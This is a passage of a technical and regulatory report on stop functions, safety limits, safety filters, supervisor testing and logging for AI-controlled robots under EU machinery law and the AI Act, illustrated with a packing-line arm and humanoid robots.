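The remedy is to compare every change with the last full assessment instead of the last setting. The manager could require a new assessment once any limit has moved more than 10 per cent in total. A change in the surroundings should also require one, even if the limits stay the same, for instance when the firm moves a second worker to the next bench.

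Widening a high-risk robot's limits can also have legal consequences. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* leaves open whether writing its own limits could be enough to make a deployer the provider. Choosing limits within the range that the maker tested seems unlikely to do so, but going beyond that range might. Behaviour can also drift when nobody changes a setting, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* says the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents.

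Regular reviews are meant to catch such changes, but some face opposition from industry. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to a full inspection of driverless vehicles every 90 days and to compulsory test drives. It calls the fixed interval disproportionate because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously and already undergo other inspections.

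Bitkom is right that a machine can often detect worn brakes and failing sensors better than an inspector who visits quarterly. But self-diagnosis only compares a machine with its settings. If the packing-line arm is allowed to move at 0.78 metres per second and does so, it will report no fault, even if that limit is too high.

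## Designing the stop function and the automatic safety limits

The speed cap on the packing line protects the worker only if something enforces it when the arm's neural network goes wrong, and the stop button has to work then too. EU machinery law sets requirements for both, whether or not the arm contains a high-risk AI system.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, faults in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, nor must foreseeable human errors or outside attacks. Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The machine must not drop or throw anything it is holding.

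A learned controller by itself can hardly meet the rule about faults, because nobody can show that a large network will never produce a dangerous command. But the rule applies to the whole control system, so the maker can comply by adding a part that keeps a dangerous command from having a dangerous effect.

The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A plant manager can therefore lower a robot arm's speed cap freely, but raise it only within the range the manufacturer assessed. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

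Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning damaged or altered software. The maker must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration. For example, connecting a technician's laptop to add a new item to the packing program must not create a hazard, and the machine must record any change to the speed cap.

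Section 1.2.4 covers three kinds of stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to a standstill, after which the energy supply to its motors must be off. An operational stop leaves the power on for practical reasons, and the machine must monitor the standstill. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, such as opening a gripper.

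Emergency stop devices must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so the supervisor's button cannot be the packing-line worker's main protection against a blow. A maker may leave the device out if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. That exception is unlikely to cover the packing-line arm, because a button still helps with slow faults.

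### What a remote supervisor must see and do

Section 3.2.4 applies to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a self-driving warehouse robot, but not to an arm bolted to the floor. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function and must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The regulation defines the function as remote, "non permanent" surveillance, so nobody has to watch the robot all the time.

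When the function is active, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning. The robot must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need intervention. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. A person who steers the robot by remote control is a driver under the regulation, and different rules apply.

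Read literally, section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor to start, move or stop the robot only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. These conditions make sense for starting and moving the robot but not for stopping it, because a supervisor whose camera picture has just frozen has more reason to stop the robot. Section 1.2.1 supports reading the conditions as not applying to stopping, since it requires that manual and automatic stopping be unimpeded.

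Under section 3.3, the robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when somebody orders an action remotely. If the supervisor sends a warehouse robot to its parking bay and a colleague is standing in the way, the robot must still protect the colleague.

de Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, a summary of doctoral research on off-road machines, calls the supervisor's role "event-based intervention". The machine handles ordinary hazards and calls a person when something unusual happens. de Koning proposes grading machines by how well they notice a hazard and how well they can respond to it, compared with human reaction times, but says it is still an open question how effective the method is.

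The regulation's section on ergonomics supports the same arrangement. Makers must keep operators' fatigue and stress as low as possible, taking into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A job that requires someone to watch a robot arm for eight hours, ready to press a button within half a second, fits that principle badly.

### Three stop categories

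Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines the categories, and *Stop Categories*, part of a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them. The last two columns apply them to the packing line.

| Category | What happens | Possible use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power off at once | The speed monitor has failed | The arm may leave its path, and a powered gripper may open |
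| 1 | Controlled braking, then power off | Somebody presses the emergency stop | Braking needs working drives |
| 2 | Controlled braking, power stays on | The arm waits while the worker clears the bench | The arm could move again if monitoring fails |

In a category 0 stop, each joint may brake as hard as it can, so the arm can deviate from its programmed path, according to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, a copy of a robot manual. The manual suggests this stop for when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety control has a fault. It still works when the electronics that would brake the arm smoothly are unreliable. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while braking, which is preferable if a worker's head is beside that path.

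*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, states that a category 2 stop may not be used in the event of danger. This is a problem for robots that are dangerous without power.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Suppose the packing-line arm is holding a five-kilogram box when the power goes off. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, the box falls. A spring-closed gripper will keep holding the box, but it will also keep holding a worker's trapped finger. The designer could use springs and add a release that the worker can operate with their free hand.

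A surgical robot may have no single safe way to stop. If its joints go limp while an instrument is gripping a blood vessel, the arm's weight could pull on the vessel. If the joints lock, the instrument stays still while the patient's body moves with each breath. It may be safer for the robot to hold its position with little force until the surgeon releases the tissue and withdraws the instrument. The maker has to work out the safe state for each step of the operation.

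A balancing humanoid falls over when its motors lose power, and it may land on people nearby. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) frames the problem as whether the robot would "survive the stop" if someone pressed the button. To stop safely, the robot needs a separate fallback controller that keeps it balanced and brings it to a stable posture.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a certifiable stop for a humanoid robot at Siemens. A small Unitree G1 carried cubes inside a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain monitored the open side, and a certified safety controller sent stop signals to the robot by radio. The robot was supposed to respond by standing still with its motors on.

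| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input reaches the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms before a timeout |
| Robot receives the signal | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, based on the normal radio delay. With the full 192 milliseconds, the total is almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about two metres in that time, more than the length of the cell's shorter side.

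Most of the delay comes from the robot's legs. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. When the team interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials are too few to show that it will nearly always do so.

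Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this response to a category 1 stop, but it looks more like category 2, because the power has to stay on while the robot stands. If wenglor's rule applies, the humanoid's only safe stop is of a kind not allowed in an emergency. The robot could avoid this problem by sitting or kneeling after it stops and then switching off its motors, provided it can do so without hitting anyone.

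### Deciding whether a humanoid should try to stop

A humanoid is sometimes moving too fast to stop without falling. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stop controller for the G1, along with two networks that estimate whether a stop will succeed. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable in each of the last five control cycles. Otherwise it damps its joints and goes down.

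In simulation, the stop controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time at speeds below two metres per second, but became much less reliable between two and three. The team also tried five movements on a real robot, 30 times each. The robot failed 28 times in the hardest movement, and three times, once and once in the three easiest. The paper gives conflicting results for the second hardest, with one failure in 30 in its list of counts and a failure rate of 50 per cent in the next sentence.

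The decision rule prevents most failed stops but also causes unnecessary falls. In another simulated test, 797 of 16,161 attempted stops ended in a fall. The rule would have approved only 31 of these, but it would also have rejected 1,491 attempts that would have succeeded. Because each rejection puts the robot into a damped fall, the robot would have gone down about 2,290 times instead of 797. The rule is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop, which depends on who is standing beside the robot. A maker using such a rule in a factory would have to adjust it to account for the people there as well as damage to the machine.

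### What current standards say about a safe state

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the committee responsible for the standard, explains the changes. Part 2 of the standard lists safety functions and assigns each a default performance level from a to e, where e is the most reliable. An emergency stop needs level c by default, while a protective stop and reduced-speed monitoring need level d. The committee thus expects more reliability from the automatic protective stop than from the emergency stop button, which fits the button's role as a backup.

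Reduced speed may not exceed 250 millimetres per second, a figure that Helander and colleagues called arbitrary in 1987.

The new edition also requires a normal stop that works safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load. This is partly to keep people from using the emergency stop to switch the robot off at the end of a shift. Designers may depart from the default performance levels if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment.

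The Commission listed both parts of the standard in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, but under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027. Makers that sell robots after the change should check whether the Commission has also listed the standard under the regulation.

None of this solves the humanoid's problem. Ding and colleagues note that ISO 10218 assumes a robot reaches its safe state by stopping or losing power. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, also excludes medical robots and robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover the surgical robot or a delivery robot in a hospital corridor.

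A separate standard for balancing robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which could become unstable without power. Novanta, a sensor company that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 and should take three years. The German standards body DIN also lists it as a planned European standard. If the schedule holds, the standard will appear at about the time the AI duties for machinery start, in August 2028. Until then, makers of humanoids have to justify the robot's safe state from their own risk assessments.

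### Limits on speed, distance and force

A protective stop is the last step in a chain of automatic limits. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down before anyone gets close enough to need one. On the packing line, where the arm may move at only 0.25 metres per second when a visitor is within two metres of its reach, this could work as follows:

1. A scanner measures 2.05 metres to the visitor.
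2. The safety controller subtracts the largest possible measurement error, say 0.1 metres, which leaves 1.95.
3. Because this is less than two metres, it orders the arm to slow to 0.25 metres per second.
4. A separate speed sensor checks that the arm has slowed down in time.
5. If it has not, the safety controller triggers a protective stop.

ISO 10218 also describes functions that limit a robot's stopping time or stopping distance. An arm carrying a heavy box takes longer to stop, so it has to move more slowly to stay within the same stopping distance.

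The worker at the bench is always close to the arm, so distance alone can't protect them. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it from causing injury. The standard distinguishes between clamping, which traps the hand, and a push, which leaves the hand free to move away. It limits both force and pressure, because the same force does more damage on a small area. For example, a force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a 20-square-centimetre pad, but 200 newtons per square centimetre when applied through the half-square-centimetre corner of a metal box.

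A force limit takes effect only after contact. If the arm needs 20 milliseconds to respond, it moves another 5 millimetres at 0.25 metres per second, but 30 millimetres at full speed. Force limits therefore need a speed limit as well. The box the arm carries matters as much as the arm, so the 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot"; only a complete application, including its tool and load, can be collaborative.

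### A filter that changes commands only when necessary

A fixed speed cap slows the arm even when it is moving away from the worker. A safety filter is more selective. It sits between the controller and the motors, checks each command, and changes it only if the command would bring the robot too close to danger too quickly. The most common type uses a control barrier function, written h, which measures the remaining margin. The filter enforces the condition

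dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

For the packing-line arm, let h be the distance in metres between the gripper and the zone where the worker's hands may be. With α set to 2 per second, the filter would treat two requests to move towards the zone as follows.

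| Margin h | Fastest approach allowed | Controller requests 0.8 m/s | Controller requests 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the arm starts half a metre away and always moves as fast as the filter allows, the margin falls to about 7 centimetres after one second and 1 centimetre after two. In theory it never reaches zero. The filter doesn't change movements away from the zone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the general method, in which the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed.

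### What the filter needs to be right about

The guarantee depends on correct sensing. If the camera overestimates the margin by 10 centimetres, the filter still allows 0.2 metres per second when the gripper has already reached the zone. Old measurements have a similar effect, because an arm moving at one metre per second covers 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The designer has to subtract the largest plausible error from h.

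The filter also needs a correct model of how the robot responds to commands, and the robot needs enough braking power. An arm that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α times its speed. With α at 2 and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, that is 3 metres per second squared, and the packing-line arm can brake at up to 5. If an engineer raised α to 5 so that the arm could work faster near the bench, it would have to decelerate at 7.5 and would overrun the zone. For this arm at this speed, α must stay below about 3.3, or lower if a heavy box weakens its braking.

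People can also move faster than the filter allows for. Suppose h measured the distance to the worker's actual hand, and the hand moved towards the gripper at two metres per second from half a metre away. The margin would shrink at two metres per second even if the arm stood still. To satisfy the condition, the arm would have to retreat at one metre per second, possibly into somebody behind it. A fixed zone avoids this problem, as long as the worker's hands stay inside it.

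A recent experiment suggests the method is promising, but some claims about it rest on little testing. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a person remotely controlled a humanoid as it moved paper cups to a basket, with a box 10 centimetres wide and 6 centimetres high in the way. The filter changed the robot's motion so that its hand missed the box in all four runs. The paper concludes that the filter can "effectively ensure safety" despite real-world uncertainties. But a filter that failed half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding a collision in all four runs. The robot also located the box by QR markers, so the experiment didn't test whether it could avoid unmarked obstacles such as workers' hands.

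*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports a filter that uses a depth camera on the robot itself, which is a step towards more realistic sensing. The filter has to ignore the object the robot is supposed to touch, so an operator selects that object beforehand. The packing-line arm would need the same exception for its boxes. If a hand were then mistaken for a box, the filter would ignore the hand.

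A filter can also be too cautious. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a simpler filter that switches abruptly between the normal controller and a safety controller kept the robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also kept it from lifting the bag. A plant manager would be tempted to switch such a filter off.

### Keeping the stop and the limits separate from the controller

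The stop button and the automatic limits must act on the motors or brakes without relying on the packing-line network. If the network enforced its own speed cap, the cap would stop working when the network's program froze while commanding full speed. An attacker who altered the network could remove the cap at the same time. If the stop button only sent the network a stop signal, a faulty network could fail to act on it.

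*Physical AI* recommends that the learned controller propose actions and that an independent mechanism authorise them after checking that they are recent and admissible. On the packing line, the button, scanner and speed sensor could connect to a safety controller that can brake the arm and cut its power. The network could not change the limits stored there. The filter could run on a third computer. It has to solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle, so it may be harder for the maker to certify than a plain speed monitor. The monitor should therefore still stop the arm if the filter fails.

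An engineer can check this separation by making the network command full speed and then pressing the button. The arm should stop, and it should also stop when the engineer unplugs the network's computer.

Running the network and the filter on separate computers doesn't help much if both can miss the same hazard. If they use the same camera, a smear on the lens can hide the worker's hand from both. A speed sensor in the joints would still work, which is another reason to have a limit that doesn't depend on recognising people.

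Some researchers train the limits into the controller instead. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to climb stairs while a filter corrected its commands, and then kept to the safe behaviour without the filter. Running without the filter saves computing time, and a controller that has learned the limits will probably reach them less often. But the training isn't independent protection, because a damaged or manipulated network can lose what it learned, so it is better to keep the filter as well.

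A mobile robot also needs this separation between its own safety functions and its remote supervisor. HMS Networks' *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a vendor's guide, describes two safety circuits. The outer one carries the supervisor's stop signal by radio and can tolerate delays of up to several hundred milliseconds. The inner one, on the vehicle, detects pedestrians and must react in real time. If the radio link becomes unreliable, the robot must switch to a safe mode by itself, so HMS Networks warns that an unstable link can cause a lot of downtime.

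A humanoid's stop function can't be fully separate from its control system, because the robot needs a working balance controller to stop safely. In the Siemens test, the certified equipment extended only as far as the robot's own computer, which received the radio signal and has no safety rating. A reference system that stops a conventional machine by cutting its power has a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of operation, but nobody has established such a figure for the humanoid.

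A maker can at least separate the software that performs the task from the software that keeps the robot balanced. The stop controller by Long and colleagues takes over from whatever controller was performing the task, so a fault in the packing software need not affect the stop. But the stop controller still works by sending speed targets to a trained walking network, and a fault in that network would affect both the task and the stop. As long as the stop depends on that network, keeping people out of the robot's falling range is more dependable than relying on the stop.

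### Whether automatic limits count as human oversight

A speed cap can protect the packing-line worker from a swing that no supervisor could stop in time. It is less clear whether the maker of a high-risk robot may present such a cap as human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act.

One argument for counting the cap as human oversight is that people chose it. Article 14(3) and Recital 73 also allow built-in measures, and the cap carries out a human decision more reliably than a tired supervisor would. If this view is right, the provider can rely on the cap as its oversight measure for fast movements, and the supervisor's job can mainly be to start the arm, review its records and deal with slow faults. A robot with strict enough limits might not need anyone nearby.

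However, Article 15 already covers technical protection. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make them robust. A speed cap fits that description well. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. On this view, a cap can't meet that requirement alone, so the provider needs the cap under Article 15 and must also enable a supervisor to monitor, override and stop the arm. The risk is that the provider then stations someone at a stop button that can't prevent the most serious injury.

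Machinery law gives some support to the second view. For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation requires both automatic safety functions and a supervisory function, and neither replaces the other. The Commission could do the same in its delegated act.

Baum and Laux's test for whether a limit counts as human oversight is whether somebody can inspect and revise the setting. This is more useful than asking whether people chose the limit, because people chose every part of the machine, including the thickness of its cables. A speed cap that the plant manager reviews every month and can lower would count as oversight. A current limit inside the motor drives, known only to the maker's engineers, would count only as robustness.

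A filter can also qualify as human oversight if people can see what it does. Suppose it normally changes 300 commands a shift and the number rises to 900. Nobody has been hurt, but the network's commands are exceeding the limits more often, and the supervisor can have the network checked before a situation arises that the filter can't handle. If the filter doesn't report its changes, nobody will learn of the problem.

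Even a limit that qualifies under Article 14 meets only part of its requirements. The cap can't prevent the arm from starting when an untrained worker is at the bench, or detect that the arm is packing the wrong goods. The safest approach for a provider is therefore to document every limit under Article 15, and to list under Article 14 only the limits that a named person can inspect and tighten, together with a stop that this person can use.

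## Testing the supervisors and documenting compliance

Naming a person who is authorized to stop the packing-line arm is easy, but finding out whether that person would notice a fault in the seventh hour of a shift requires a test. Neither Article 14 nor machinery law prescribes one, and decades of research on monitoring suggest that the person could do poorly on such a test.

### Attention, trust and false alarms

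Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports the classic experiment on long monitoring. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. A robot arm is more interesting to watch than a clock hand, but the packing-line supervisor watches for four times as long, and real faults may come months apart.

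Reliable automation can make monitoring worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a malfunction. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well in both cases when watching the gauges was their only task. A supervisor who fills in forms while monitoring a robot with constant reliability is therefore in the condition where people missed the most failures.

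An alarm can direct the supervisor's attention, but dangerous movements are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. Suppose a program checks the arm's 7,200 movements a shift, wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones and catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. If one movement in ten shifts is dangerous, the supervisor gets 72 false alarms a shift, or more than 750 for each real alarm. Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and found that a warning aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. The program in this example is right 99 per cent of the time, so its maker could truthfully report high accuracy even if everybody ignored the alarm. The share of alarms that turned out to be real is more informative.

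People can also make a good system worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better and improved it where the AI wasn't. The studies examined decisions, not robot arms, but they suggest a sensible rule for the packing line, which is that the supervisor may add a stop but never cancel a protective one. A needless stop loses only a few seconds of output.

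### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich give a simple formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

fan-out = (N + I) / I

N is how long a robot can work unattended, and I is how long one interaction takes. If an arm needs an answer six times an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, N is 580 seconds and the fan-out is 30. A plant manager might conclude that one supervisor is enough for 30 arms.

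That would be a mistake if the supervisor is also there to stop faults. With only ten arms, requests from the other nine take up 18 minutes of every hour, so there is a 30 per cent chance that the supervisor is busy with one of them when a fault starts. If the supervisor divides the remaining time evenly among the ten arms, the chance that they are watching the faulty arm at that moment is 7 per cent. Fan-out measures how many requests a person can answer, and is a poor guide to whether they would see a fault that the robot hasn't reported.

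Driverless cars show the same difference. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that people assisted each car 2 to 4 per cent of the time. By those figures, assistants spent 30 to 80 per cent of their time helping cars. This can work because the car asks for help and avoids collisions by itself, but it would not work for a robot that relied on the assistant to prevent a collision.

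### Why a checklist is not enough

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* proposes an alternative to checklists in which supervisors monitor the system for a set time while testers record whether the supervisors detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override it correctly. It is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and it acknowledges that such studies are expensive and that their results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It suggests using them where a checklist gives no clear answer. It also warns that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

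Even detailed guides for assessors tend to offer only a checklist for human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into checks and classes each one as either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. It lists several tests for robustness, such as exposing the system to extreme loads, but all seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. One is to confirm that an operator can take over at any time. An assessor could confirm this on the packing line by finding a working button, without learning whether anybody would press it soon enough.

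### An acceptance test for the packing line

A better test introduces faults during normal shifts without announcing them. The plant could run it as follows:

1. The safety engineer lists the faults that the supervisor is supposed to catch and calculates the time allowed for each. A full-speed swing isn't on the list, because only automatic protection can stop it.
2. A technician programs harmless versions of these faults to occur at random times, on average once a shift, including nights and the last hour.
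3. Supervisors know that tests take place but not when.
4. The arm's log records when the fault starts, when somebody presses the button and when braking begins.
5. If nobody reacts, the fault ends by itself after 30 seconds and counts as a miss. So does a reaction that comes too late.
6. The log also counts stops without a fault. A supervisor who stops the arm every few minutes will catch everything, but the plant manager won't put up with it for long.

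In one version of the test, the arm leaves its path at 0.25 metres per second and heads for a marked spot one metre away, at the empty end of the bench. Braking has to begin within about four seconds. In another, the display suddenly shows a grip force that is too high while the real force stays the same, and the supervisor has 20 seconds to stop the arm.

The automatic limits must stay on throughout the test, and some faults are too dangerous to imitate beside a worker. The Spanish agency AESIA wants its "forced error" mode available only in test environments, because a deliberate error during real operation could cause an actual one. That restriction is right for any robot fault that could hurt somebody. The technician can test those faults with a dummy in a closed cell, though supervisors will then expect something to happen and react faster than usual.

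A maker also needs a legal basis to test a high-risk arm in a customer's plant before putting it on the market. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets member states allow such tests for machinery after they adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the Commission of it.

Suppose the drifting-arm test produces these invented results:

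| Time until braking began | Trials |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 seconds | 231 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 57 |
| More than 4 seconds | 8 |
| No reaction | 4 |

The average of the 296 reactions could be 1.7 seconds, less than half the time allowed. A report that gave only this average would leave out the 12 trials in which the arm reached the spot. The plant should publish the whole distribution and put the misses first.

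### What 300 trials can show

Even a perfect result doesn't prove that supervisors never miss a fault. If they miss a share p of all faults, the chance that they catch n independent faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This gives about 1 per cent for 300 trials and about 10 per cent for 30. The table also includes some imperfect results, which need a longer calculation.

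| Independent trials | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 12 | 6.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to reaction time, because a late reaction counts as a miss. If braking began within four seconds in all 300 trials, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that braking will begin that quickly in at least 99 per cent of similar cases.

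Whether a 1 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on how often real faults occur and how much harm a missed one could do. With 20 faults a year, supervisors would miss about one every five years. That may be acceptable if the robot would only crush a carton, but not if it could crush someone's hand.

The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose ten supervisors do 30 trials each. Each person's results resemble each other, so the 300 trials provide less information than 300 independent ones would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 77, and a perfect result supports a miss rate of at most 3.8 per cent. The engineer can't estimate ρ from a test without misses and so has to assume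 a value and justify it.

Running 300 trials takes 30 weeks at one test fault a shift, two shifts a day and five days a week. The plant could start with a stricter speed limit and relax it as results come in. If supervisors catch every fault in the first 60 trials, the results support a miss rate of at most about 5 per cent. One fault a shift is far more than supervisors would otherwise see, which probably keeps them more alert, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than the test suggests.

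A firm could also repeat a small test until its supervisors pass. If supervisors miss 3 per cent of faults, a batch of 30 trials has a 40 per cent chance of showing no misses, and three batches have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one with no misses. An assessor should ask for every batch and compare the number of trials with the arm's log.

### What Articles 12 and 19 require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other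 law provides otherwise. For high-risk AI in machinery, the Commission's delegated act must reflect both articles.

Machinery law will require longer record retention in some cases from 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires a machine to be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year.

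Article 12 refers to events, so it doesn't require anyone to store each of the 1.44 million commands in a shift. The draft European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1, is also based on events and links its general requirements to levels of traceability. Its categories closely follow Article 12, with separate clauses on hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and support for the deployer.

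### Recording a controller with 50 cycles a second

An investigator will often need a frequent record of the arm's motion as well as a list of events. At full speed, the arm moves 1.5 metres between records made once a second, but only three centimetres between records made 50 times a second. Six months of daily shifts recorded at the full rate fill only about 29 gigabytes, including the commands and the measured position, speed and torque of all seven joints. Two cameras that each produce one megabyte a second would need about ten terabytes over the same period, so it makes more sense to keep images only around events.

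| What to record | How often |
|---|---|
| Starts, stops, alarms, requests, changes to limits, software versions | Whenever they occur |
| Joint commands and measurements | 50 times a second, continuously |
| Forces and signals from the safety controller | 1,000 times a second, from 30 seconds before an event to 10 seconds after it |
| Camera images and the supervisor's screen | Every frame, in the same 40 seconds |

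The third row needs the higher rate because a collision's peak force may last only a few milliseconds, and recording 50 times a second could miss it. To keep the 30 seconds before an event, the system has to record continuously and overwrite whatever it doesn't need. Overwriting also limits how much video of the workers the firm keeps.

Each command should include the version of the network and the time of the image it was based on. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the network misread a hand or acted on an image taken before the hand was there. All the devices also need a common clock. If two clocks differ by a tenth of a second, an investigator could misplace the arm by 15 centimetres, or wrongly conclude that the supervisor pressed the button after the arm had begun to brake. Buscemi and colleagues add that the logs should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a trace.

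### European standards on human oversight

The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight has been split into three, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The contents list from DIN shows that several of the draft's clauses deal with problems that fast robots raise. They cover the reaction timeframe, the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", overload, testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review (on the packing line, this could be the weekly chart of near misses), intervention after an alert (the arm's requests) and continuous monitoring (the supervisor at the button).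 The part on measures left to deployers includes a clause on "limitations on residual risk". If the final text keeps it, a maker may find it harder to leave a serious danger for the packing firm's supervisor to handle.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's scope as "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard covers a robot's AI system in the same way as software that ranks job applicants. Machinery standards such as ISO 13855 and ISO 10218 still cover braking distances and stop functions.

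The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. But iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts that the logging part will be published on 30 May 2027, a year after its public enquiry began. If the oversight part also takes a year from the start of its enquiry, it will appear around August 2027.

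A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission references it in the Official Journal. This took about three months after adoption for the quality management standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, the oversight standard would create the presumption in November 2027, only weeks before the duties for Annex III uses begin. Makers of machinery on the product route would have about nine months before their duties begin.

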